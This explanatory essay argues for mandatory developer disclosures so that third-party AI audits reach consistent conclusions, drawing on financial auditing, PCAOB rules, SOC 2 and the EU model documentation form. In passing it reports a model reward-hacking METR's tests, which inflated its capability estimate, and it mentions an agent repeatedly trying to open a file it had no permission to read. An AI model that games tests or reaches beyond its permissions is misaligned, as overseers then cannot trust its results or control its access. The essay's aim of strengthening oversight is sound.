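# Mandatory disclosures as a basis for consistent third-party AI audits

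## What an AI audit is and what auditors need from developers

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Customers, insurers, investors and governments have an interest in these conclusions because they cannot inspect the systems themselves. The developer holds the model, the test results and the records of how it decided to release the product.

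*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines AI auditing strictly, as rigorous checks of a leading developer's safety and security claims and practices by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, written in January 2026, no such auditing existed yet. There was a small field of outside assessors, including non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research (which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models) and SecureBio (which focuses on biological risks), as well as government institutes in Britain and the United States. Together they probably had a few hundred full-time staff.

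These assessors can judge only from what the developer gives them, which the two sides mostly agree on case by case. Two audits can therefore disagree simply because the auditors saw different information. One proposed remedy is mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to hand over a fixed set of information.

### Evaluations, certificates and auditability

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model does or can do, for example by giving it 500 hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it similarly, as one test within a broader assessment that may also rest on documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or a company, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into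 training. Most of what developers now publish as third-party assessment is evaluation in the narrow sense.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Under the EU AI Act, for example, independent organisations called notified bodies check certain high-risk systems against the Act's requirements before the systems go on the market. An audit can lead to a certificate or to a report with many reservations.

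Whether anyone can audit an AI system depends partly on how its developer built and documented it. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) call this property auditability and define it as the capacity of a system, including the processes that produced it, to undergo systematic and independent assessment. They distinguish it from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it reaches its outputs). An auditor can still assess a model whose answers nobody can explain if the developer kept the logs, data records and documentation. Developers often do not keep them, and Verma and colleagues describe a fast-moving industry in which developers treat documentation as time-consuming and optional. Any disclosure law therefore also has to require developers to keep records, because they cannot hand over records they never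 made.

### Disclosure to the public, to an auditor and to a regulator

Disclosure is information that a developer gives to someone outside the organization. What the developer can reasonably include depends heavily on who receives it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company shows that material to outside evaluators, who then report their conclusions.

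METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports illustrates the gap between what auditors use and what developers publish. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A member of the public with only the published report could not have repeated the review.

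Regulators are a third audience. They may have the power to demand information, but auditors do not automatically receive it. The word "transparency" can obscure this distinction because its meaning varies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it for some private disclosures to regulators and to companies that build on a model, while Brundage and colleagues reserve it for information that is fully public. A law that requires "transparency" may therefore give auditors no new information.

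Public disclosure still helps auditors because it commits the company to claims that someone can check. Brundage and colleagues note that current work rarely verifies anything, in part because developers' claims are too vague to verify.

### Subject, criteria and evidence

Every audit needs a defined subject, criteria to judge it by, and evidence. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an explainer from the AI audit firm BABL AI, takes this structure from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. Under that standard, someone measures a subject against criteria, and the party responsible for the subject has a different role from the practitioner who gives the conclusion.

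A model's name is not enough to identify the subject of an AI audit, because behaviour also depends on the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model), the tools the model can use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and its settings. Together with the model version, these make up the system configuration. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the audit and the audit's conclusion no longer applies to the product. They also point out that a developer runs many systems at once. An accurate audit of the well-behaved flagship model can therefore miss a riskier internal one.

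Criteria are the rules or benchmarks against which an auditor judges findings. They can come from law, industry practice or the developer's own policies. Without criteria, an auditor who finds that a system helps with 2% of harmful requests has no basis for deciding whether that rate is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to settle such questions.

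Auditors get their evidence from audit inputs, meaning everything they work from: documents, logs, data, access to the model, computing power to run tests, and interviews.

### Two senses of consistency, and a worked case

People who ask for consistent audits may want different auditors to reach the same conclusion about one system, or they may want to be able to compare conclusions about different developers. Brundage and colleagues call the first inter-rater reliability, and their definition requires that the auditors have the same evidence. Auditors can agree about each developer without making the developers comparable. For example, ten auditors might all find that company X follows its own safety policy, and ten others that company Y follows its own, even though Y's policy is far laxer.

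Two auditors can get very different results from the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose auditors A and B each send it the same 1,000 harmful requests and count how often it gives the help requested. A tests the product as customers use it, with its safeguards on, and counts 20 harmful answers, or 2%. B tests a version without the safeguards and counts 600, or 60%. Chance does not explain the difference, because with 1,000 requests the margin of error is about one percentage point for A and three for B.

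Both auditors measured correctly, but A measured how well the safeguards hold up against these requests, while B measured what the model will do without them. B's result matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around the filters. If the criterion were, for example, that harmful compliance must stay below 5%, A would pass the system and B would fail it.

Comparability is lost in the same way. Suppose A's report covers one company's model and B's covers a rival's, and the rival's model looks thirty times worse. But B tested that model without its safeguards, and with them on, it might comply 1% of the time or 50%. The two reports therefore can't be compared, and if they leave out the configuration, readers can't tell.

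Both kinds of test are normal practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI (2026) noted in August that some outside cyber tests deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability instead of the behaviour of the public product. In its playbook, the company asks evaluators to state whether a test is meant to show capability, the strength of safeguards, or a comparison between models, since each needs its own set-up. In the hypothetical case, one line in each report about the configuration would have prevented the false comparison, but B would still have needed access to the version with safeguards to make the missing measurement.

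### How outside assessment works now

The lack of common practice was already a complaint in October 2024, when the researcher Deb Raji listed the weak standardisation of audits and certification among the barriers that AI auditors face. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the workshop where she spoke.

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of third-party AI audits at the start of 2026. Developers took part voluntarily and negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each assessor. Regulators and the public rarely saw the terms. Most assessors had only black-box access, meaning they could query the model and read its answers but not see its inner workings. A few had more access, such as to the model's written reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards. Assessors seldom had longer than a few weeks and sometimes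 had only days. Some found that, without telling them, the developer had updated the model partway through or had switched them to a weaker version when its servers were busy.

Developers also had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Contract terms are usually secret, but OpenAI published excerpts in November 2025. They require assessors to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval and treat the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Several assessors have published their own reports after this review. None of this is evidence that OpenAI suppressed a finding, but an outsider cannot tell what the review removed or what the assessor decided not to submit.

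The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes AI auditing, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

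Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since each given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This voluntary access is probably the closest developers have come to giving auditors a common set of inputs. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, while keeping the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Deeper access should make METR's conclusions about Anthropic better founded, but it may also make them harder to compare with conclusions about a developer whose auditor had only a public interface and two weeks.

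### The case for mandatory disclosure, and the main doubt

If the law required developers to give every auditor of a frontier model the same core information in the same form, auditors would no longer reach different conclusions because they had seen different things. A legal duty would also make auditors less dependent on developers' goodwill. At present, an auditor who embarrasses a developer may not get access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this pressure softens findings. The duty would also apply to companies that avoid scrutiny under a voluntary system and leave the burden to more careful developers. Some jurisdictions have begun to legislate, but the duties they impose vary considerably.

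The main doubt is that auditors who receive the same information may still judge it differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a small example of this problem. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic and METR hardly disagreed about the numbers, but they differed on how to describe them, and the two phrasings would give readers rather different impressions. The example is limited evidence of how auditors might differ, since Anthropic was the subject of the review and not a second auditor.

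A larger gap appeared in METR's test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI discusses in its playbook. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task takes a human. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two auditors with the same records could reach either figure, depending on how closely they read the records and which successes they disqualified.

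Disclosure is therefore not enough by itself, since auditors would also need shared criteria, compatible methods and enough skill to use what they receive. This doubt does not seem to defeat the proposal. If two auditors disagree after working from the same file, a third person can go through it and find where they diverged. Nobody can tell whether auditors disagree at all when their files differ, as in the case of A and B.

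What should be in the file? Brundage and colleagues catalogue more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might ask for, from system prompts to board minutes. Most of them fit into four groups:

- System identity: which configuration the auditor is examining, and whether it matches the one in use.
- Test records: what the developer tested, under what conditions and with what results, including the logs that would let someone check the scoring.
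- Access: the means for auditors to run tests of their own, on versions with and without safeguards where the question calls for both, and to see confidential material.
- Company records: incident reports, release decisions, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with the staff involved. An auditor uses these partly to find out whether the developer has left something out of the other three.

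## How financial reporting rules give auditors a common starting point

Law and accounting rules settle most of what a US public company's accounts must contain, so the company and its auditor do not negotiate the contents. Auditing standards set out how the auditor should respond if the company withholds information. People who want mandatory disclosure for AI often start from this system. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, calls it "an obvious referent for AI assurance" in *Financial Assurance* (2024).

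### From the securities acts to accounting principles

The system grew out of the stock market crash of 1929. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes the market of that time as a "wild west" in which companies misrepresented their finances to investors. After the crash, the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles", or GAAP.

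Congress followed with the Securities Act of 1933, which mainly covers companies offering shares or bonds to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which mainly covers securities that already trade. These laws require companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and report their finances truthfully, regularly and in a standard format. Congress left the accounting rules to accountants, who, according to O'Reilly, mostly standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries. Since 1973 a non-profit organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has maintained GAAP. The SEC recognises the board's standards as authoritative but, as NTIA points out, keeps the legal power to set its own.

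GAAP gives auditors their criteria. Suppose a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February. Under GAAP, the sale normally counts in December, when the customer takes control of the goods, and the unpaid bill appears in the year-end accounts as a receivable (money customers owe). Without GAAP, a company might just as honestly count the sale in February, when the cash arrives. Two auditors who accepted different conventions would then disagree about the year's revenue without either making a mistake, as in the earlier example where one auditor tested a model with its safeguards and the other tested it without them.

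### Assertions and evidence

A company that publishes accounts is making claims, even if it never spells them out. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence for public companies, sorts these claims into five kinds of assertion. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies.) If the balance sheet has a line that reads "receivables: $10 million", management is asserting roughly the following:

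- Existence or occurrence: customers really did owe this money on the balance sheet date.
- Completeness: the figure leaves out nothing that belongs in it.
- Valuation or allocation: the amount is right, after allowing for customers who will never pay.
- Rights and obligations: the company owns the debts and has not, for example, sold them to a bank.
- Presentation and disclosure: the accounts classify and describe the debts properly.

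Each assertion needs a different check. To test existence, an auditor might start from the company's list of invoices and look for proof of delivery. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from delivery records and look for sales missing from the list, because checking only the listed invoices would not reveal omissions.

The same approach could make an AI developer's claims easier to audit. The statement "We tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release" contains at least four claims: that the tests took place, that they covered the version the company released, that the company scored them correctly, and that it left out no unfavourable results. An auditor could confirm three of these without knowing whether the fourth is true.

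Auditors need enough relevant and reliable evidence. Under AS 1105, they cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider than from inside the company, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than indirectly. Asking staff questions is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works.

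Auditors must also test whether the information a company produces is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it, and check that it is detailed enough for the audit. If the company passes on an electronic copy of something it received from outside, such as a bank statement, the auditor must find out where it came from and whether the company could have altered it, then test either the information or the controls over it. Mandatory disclosure therefore gives financial auditors something to test. A law that made AI developers hand over their test records, but gave auditors no means of checking them, would leave out the verification that financial audits require.

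### Signed representations

Auditors must also obtain a signed letter in which management confirms what it has told them. The letter's standard statements include one that management has made all financial records and related data available. PCAOB's *AI 28* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") notes that no materiality limit applies to that statement. An error or omission is material if it is large enough to change the judgement of someone relying on the audit. Managers therefore can't justify withholding a file by saying it seemed too small to matter.

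The letter counts as evidence, but an older version of the PCAOB standard states that it does not replace the auditor's own procedures. A dishonest executive can sign a false letter. The letter is probably more useful for establishing responsibility, because someone who withheld a document has also signed a false statement and can't easily claim that the auditor never asked.

If management refuses to sign the representation letter, PCAOB's *AS 2805* rules out a clean opinion, and the auditor ordinarily gives no opinion or resigns. The auditor must also reconsider how far to trust management's other statements.

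### Audit opinions and withheld evidence

A clean or "unqualified" opinion means that the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects", in the wording of PCAOB's *AS 3101*. Auditors who can't say that have three alternatives. One is a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for the effects of a particular matter, according to the definition that the Center for Audit Quality (2020) quotes. The lecture notes *Auditors’ Reports* distinguish the other two by how much of the accounts the problem affects and by whether it lies in the accounting or in the evidence.

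| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Enough evidence and no material problem |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a named matter | A material but contained error or gap in the evidence |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | Material and widespread departures from GAAP |
| Disclaimer | No opinion | A material and widespread gap in the evidence |

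A scope limitation is a gap in the evidence caused by a restriction on the auditor's work. The restriction may come from the client or from circumstances, such as poor records or an auditor starting too late to observe the annual stock count. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, either kind may require the auditor to qualify or disclaim an opinion, and the report must then give the reasons. The rule is stricter when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, in which case the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

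The SEC generally does not accept annual accounts that come with a disclaimer of opinion. A finance director who considers withholding a contract from the auditor therefore has to weigh what the contract would reveal against the risk that the SEC will reject the accounts.

AI assessors have no equivalent rule. If a developer refuses to provide a version of its model without safeguards, the assessor can test the public version and publish a favourable report about that. A careful assessor will mention the refusal, but no rule requires it, and no regulator rejects the report. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would show readers how far an audit relied on the company's own information. The top level is reserved for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. The levels would help readers recognise a shallow audit, but would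 not by themselves penalise a developer for allowing nothing deeper.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

By 2001 all of this except the oversight board was in place, but Enron, an energy company with audited accounts, still collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added duties for companies and auditors.

For companies, the main addition concerned internal controls, the routines that keep financial records accurate. A typical control stops the employee who sends out invoices from also recording the payments, because one person doing both could steal money and hide it. Management must now assess each year whether these controls work, and at larger companies the auditor must report on them too. Auditors can't inspect every entry when a company has millions of transactions, so they depend heavily on the process that produced the entries.

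The act ended auditors' self-regulation by creating the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation that registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. The SEC approves the board's rules, standards and budget. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI.

FASB sets the accounting rules, which determine what a company has to report, and the PCAOB sets the auditing rules, which determine how the auditor has to check it. A law that only made AI developers disclose more would provide a counterpart to the accounting rules but leave each auditor to decide how to check the disclosures.

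### A worked example

Suppose a company reports $10 million of receivables, made up of 1,000 invoices for $10,000 each. The auditor sets materiality at $0.5 million, draws 100 invoices at random and looks for supporting documents. The auditor finds them for 97 invoices but can find no order, delivery record or later payment for the other three.

Three in 100 is 3%, and 3% of $10 million is $0.3 million. That projected error is below materiality, so the auditor might be tempted to stop. But a sample of 100 could easily contain fewer bad invoices than its fair share. The auditor therefore asks how high the true error rate could be before a result this good became implausible. For a one-sided 95% limit, that means finding the rate *p* at which the chance of drawing three or fewer bad invoices is exactly 5%:

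P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The solution is an upper limit of about 7.6%, or $0.76 million. Adjusting for the fact that the sample is a tenth of all the invoices would lower the limit slightly, but not below $0.5 million, so the auditor can't yet rule out a material error and has to test further. A larger sample might settle the question. If the auditor had drawn 400 invoices from the start and found 12 unsupported, the error rate would still be 3%, but the upper limit would be about $0.48 million, just under materiality.

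Much of this calculation depends on common disclosure rules. GAAP determines what counts as a receivable, so the auditor knows which invoices belong in the total. The company has to keep a ledger that lists all of them, and the auditor needs that ledger to draw a random sample and to get the total onto which the 3% is projected. The auditor also has to check that the ledger is complete, because an error rate for 1,000 listed invoices doesn't cover unlisted ones. Companies keep broadly similar orders, delivery notes and payment records, so two auditors would usually agree on whether an invoice has support.

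The sample size, the 95% confidence level and the materiality threshold come from auditing standards and the auditor's own judgement, not from the company's disclosures. A second auditor who set materiality at $1 million would accept the balance despite the same three bad invoices. So even in finance, auditors with identical information can reach different conclusions, though here they would differ over only one number, the materiality threshold.

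AS 1105 also allows an auditor to select suspicious invoices deliberately, but not to project the results onto the rest. If the three bad invoices had come from a hand-picked group of 100 suspicious ones, the $0.3 million figure would be meaningless. AI testers often similarly look for failures by trying the requests they think are most likely to break a model. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a 3% failure rate among those requests does not estimate how often the product fails for its customers.

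### What comparable accounts do for auditors

Shared rules also let auditors check one company's accounts against those of similar companies. The PCAOB's standards call such comparisons analytical procedures. If the company in the example has annual sales of $60 million, its $10 million of receivables equals about 61 days of sales. If similar companies typically collect payment in 40 days, the auditor would expect receivables of about $6.6 million and ask about the other $3.4 million. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a large customer with generous payment terms, or the company may have recorded sales that never happened.

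The comparison works only because the other companies count sales and receivables the same way. If each had its own convention, the 21-day difference might reflect only accounting policy. Similarly, if one AI developer reports five safety incidents and a rival reports fifty, the difference may reflect only how each defines an incident, unless the auditor knows that both use the same definition.

### Inspection results

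Auditors can still do poor work under shared rules. PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits every year if the firm has more than 100 public clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Part I.A of the inspection report lists the most serious deficiencies, where the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

In 2025 the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. They found such deficiencies in 23% of the audits, down from 38% the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate varies greatly by type of firm.

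| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| All six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Even among the six largest US firms, failure rates for inspected audits in 2025 ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 34% at BDO (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). All six apply the same auditing standards. Because their clients differ and inspectors choose audits largely by risk, the figures are neither a fair comparison of the firms nor an estimate of the failure rate across all audits. Still, a gap that wide suggests that audit quality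 depends a good deal on the auditor, even under the same rules.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, and an opinion can be correct without it. But investors are paying for an opinion supported by evidence, and a firm that skips the work will sometimes be wrong.

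It is also hard to tell how much audits have improved. The Big Four's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell to 20% and then to 8%. A legal commentator in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) finds the latest drop implausible because the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years, and the commentator calculates a chance of about 1 in 6,000 that random variation explains its latest drop.

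The alternative explanation is that inspections became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff. The commentator suspects that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The odds of 1 in 6,000 don't help to determine whether audits improved or inspections softened, nor do they rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked. By contrast, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that international audit regulators recorded slightly more findings in 2025 than in 2024, continuing a rise that began in 2022.

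Even after decades of shared accounting rules and more than twenty years of inspections, auditors lacked adequate evidence in nearly a quarter of the audits that inspectors examined. This record is discouraging for AI, but it also shows why a written standard is useful. People can argue about whether the right figure is 8% or 15% only because inspectors can compare audit files with that standard. Nobody could calculate a deficiency rate for AI audits today, because there is no agreed standard for them.

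### "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles"

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, began arguing in June 2023 that AI regulation should start with mandatory disclosure. He later co-founded the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, to work out what companies should disclose. His proposal closely follows the history of GAAP. AI companies would first share the measurements and controls they already use to run their products. An industry organisation would turn the best of these into standard metrics, perhaps called "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", and update them as practice improved. Companies would register their AI systems and regularly report the metrics, some to the public and some only to auditors.

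O'Reilly expects much of the pressure to come from the market. Investors and lenders read company accounts because their own money is at stake, and he suspects that disclosures to such readers would bring far more scrutiny than a central AI auditing agency could. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make a similar case for standardised AI disclosures that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors could use, though they do not think markets alone can protect the public.

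NTIA's 2024 analysis summarised related suggestions from public comments, some of them from interested parties. Under one, public companies that work with AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and auditors would report on the assessment, as they do for financial controls. Under another, auditors would disclose their methods and the terms of their engagement, because AI audits take many forms and readers need to know which kind they are reading. This second idea needs no new accounting language and would address one complaint about current AI assessments, whose contracts are mostly secret. The description of financial reporting as "the gold standard" came from PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms, which would presumably gain business from such audits.

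When the AI Disclosures Project republished O'Reilly's essay in August 2025, a year after its founding, it admitted in a foreword that its attempt to write the principles "didn't get very far initially" and that it had struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology. It still believed in the goal but had changed its approach. Technology companies already collect telemetry, automatic records of what their systems do, to monitor performance and security. The project now hopes that regulators and outside auditors can use these records, and that engineers can build disclosure into the protocols through which AI systems communicate.

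Telemetry is a promising source of evidence, partly because companies rely on the records themselves and have reason to keep them accurate. But it leaves the language problem mostly unsolved. A log may show that an AI agent tried 40 times to open a file it had no permission to read, but someone still has to define whether that counts as one incident, 40 incidents or an ordinary software fault.

### Where the analogy with accounting fails

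The most obvious advantage accountants have over AI auditors is that accounts state everything in dollars. An auditor can add an overstated receivable to an unrecorded debt and compare the total with one materiality threshold. AI test results come in different units, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model fulfils or the length of the tasks it can complete, and these can't be added together. If a developer overstated its model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by two percentage points and failed to record one security breach, nobody could say whether the combined error was material.

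Could AI risks go into dollars too? Tomei and colleagues offer a formula for investors in which the value of an AI project is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) its standard deviation and λ the investor's aversion to risk. A project with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $4 million is worth $8 million to an investor with λ = 0.5 and only $2 million to a more cautious one with λ = 2. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this return is the investor's own and leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it explicitly. That is a serious omission for AI safety, where much of the worry is about people who never bought the product. It also weakens O'Reilly's expectation that investors will provide the scrutiny.

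Accounting is not always exact. Auditors spend much of their time on estimates, such as how many customers will default or what a patent is worth, and reasonable accountants can differ by millions. Because they use a common unit, they can at least measure how far apart they are.

Accountants also have double-entry bookkeeping. A company that sells $10,000 of goods on credit records the amount twice, as revenue and as a receivable. When the customer pays, cash rises and receivables fall by $10,000, and the bank has its own record of the payment. If someone deletes only one side of an entry, the books no longer balance. They still balance if a fraudster invents both sides of a sale or omits a transaction entirely, so the method is far from foolproof. But hiding a lie in one record usually requires falsifying others, including some that belong to other people.

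Nothing similar constrains a developer's safety tests. A company could run a test ten times, report the best result and delete the rest, and its published figures would still look consistent. The bills for computing power might suggest to an auditor that more tests took place, but they would not show the results.

The receivables example only partly applies to AI audits, for a related reason. The auditor could take a random sample of invoices because the ledger listed all of them. A developer can list the requests that users sent last month, and an auditor who drew 100 of them and found three harmful answers could do the same arithmetic. But the result would cover only last month's requests, not what a determined attacker might send next month, because no ledger lists everything that people could ask a model to do.

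Finally, the accounting bodies had old and fairly settled practices to standardise. A receivable in 2026 is much the same as one in 1936. Even so, FASB was not founded until more than forty years after the 1929 crash. Safety testing of advanced AI has existed for only a few years, and testers keep changing their methods because the models keep changing. A standard that fixed today's tests in detail could be out of date before the first audits under it were finished.

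These differences are a strong argument against an AI version of GAAP, at least for now, but a much weaker one against borrowing the audit procedures used with it. An auditor can separate a claim into assertions, require an executive to sign a statement that the company has provided all the relevant records, and refuse a clean opinion when the company withholds evidence, without measuring anything in dollars or relying on double-entry bookkeeping.

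### SOC 2 and the description of a system

Accountants already audit things that have no dollar value. Companies that store or process other companies' data, such as cloud providers, commonly hire an accounting firm to produce a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, the report covers controls over the security, availability and processing integrity of a system and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in it. A related report, SOC 3, is for general use.

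Management first discloses how the company's system works, in a description that follows criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants. The description must cover the company's services, the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data involved, and the controls in place. Management must also assert that the description is accurate. The auditor then examines whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed. In a "type 2" examination, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

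Suppose a cloud company's description includes a control under which departing employees lose their access within 24 hours. The auditor can draw a sample from the list of people who left and compare each departure date with the time the account closed. If three of 50 former employees kept their access for a week, the auditor reports the exceptions, and customers can decide how much they care. No one has to put a monetary value on them, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what the company meant by its "system" or its "access policy".

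AI assurance is beginning to borrow from this model. Practitioners interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy expect AI engagements to resemble SOC work, and some already present their results in the style of a SOC 3 summary. But they also say that AI lacks agreed criteria. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware says that the vendor first has to consider which risks it wants to address, a step she calls "scope negotiation" that later helps determine the criteria for its systems. Auditors who use general frameworks for managing AI risk have to supplement them, either alone or with the software developers, and two firms could easily supplement the same framework in different ways.

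SOC 2 has a milder form of the same weakness. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include the other categories and designs its own controls. One provider may promise to remove access within 24 hours and another within five days, and both can receive a clean report, so a customer has to read the descriptions in the reports to compare them.

Readers at least have descriptions that both providers had to write to the same criteria. An AI developer could write such a description before there is agreement on how to measure safety. It would have to state which system configuration it was submitting for audit and sign a statement that customers were using the same one.

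## Disclosures that identify the system being audited

A signed description of a system helps an auditor only if it includes the details that affect how the system behaves. For an AI product, these details concern the model, everything the developer has put around it, and where people use it.

### What the auditor needs to know

The first disclosures are the model's version and its lineage, meaning the earlier models from which the developer built it. An auditor needs the version to tell whether last month's test results apply to the model now on sale, and the lineage to tell which known flaws it may have inherited. Developers often train an existing model further, or train a small model on a larger one's answers, so it is worth checking the new model for problems found in the earlier one.

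The architecture, meaning how the model's parts fit together, helps an auditor judge whether the tests covered the whole model. An auditor who doesn't know that a model has a component for reading images may test it only with text and miss harmful requests that users could hide in pictures. Training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, helps an auditor judge whether the model is close enough to its predecessor for the old results to still apply. It is only a rough guide, because better training methods can also make a model more capable. A summary of the training data helps an auditor judge whether the model had already seen the test questions and whether the developer removed the dangerous material it claims to have removed.

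The auditor also has to know why the system behaves as it does. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model's training, an instruction in the system prompt or a separate filter. The developer can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, and a thief who copies the model doesn't have to run the filter. An auditor who knows neither the prompt nor the safeguards therefore can't tell how durable the refusal is. The auditor also needs to know which tools the model can use, because a model with access to a database might delete it rather than just advise someone to do so.

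Some products also use routing, in which software sends easy requests to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger one. Suppose the small model helps with 4% of harmful requests and the large one with 1%. If 90% of harmful requests go to the small model, the product helps with 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7% of them. An auditor who tested only the large model would report 1%. If the developer later splits harmful requests evenly between the models, the rate falls to 2.5%, although neither model has changed.

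An auditor who doesn't know where the system runs can't say whom it could harm, and may overlook a version that only the company's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or company from one part of it.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to document a standard list of facts about a model before it goes on the market, and they can use the *Model Documentation Form* to do it. Tick boxes beside each field show who may receive the answer: the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these models), national authorities, or "downstream providers" (companies that build products on someone else's model).

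| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, versions covered, release dates, parent models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| General architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input and output sizes, other assets on offer such as code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
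| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution channels and licences | Yes | Yes | Those relevant to them |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
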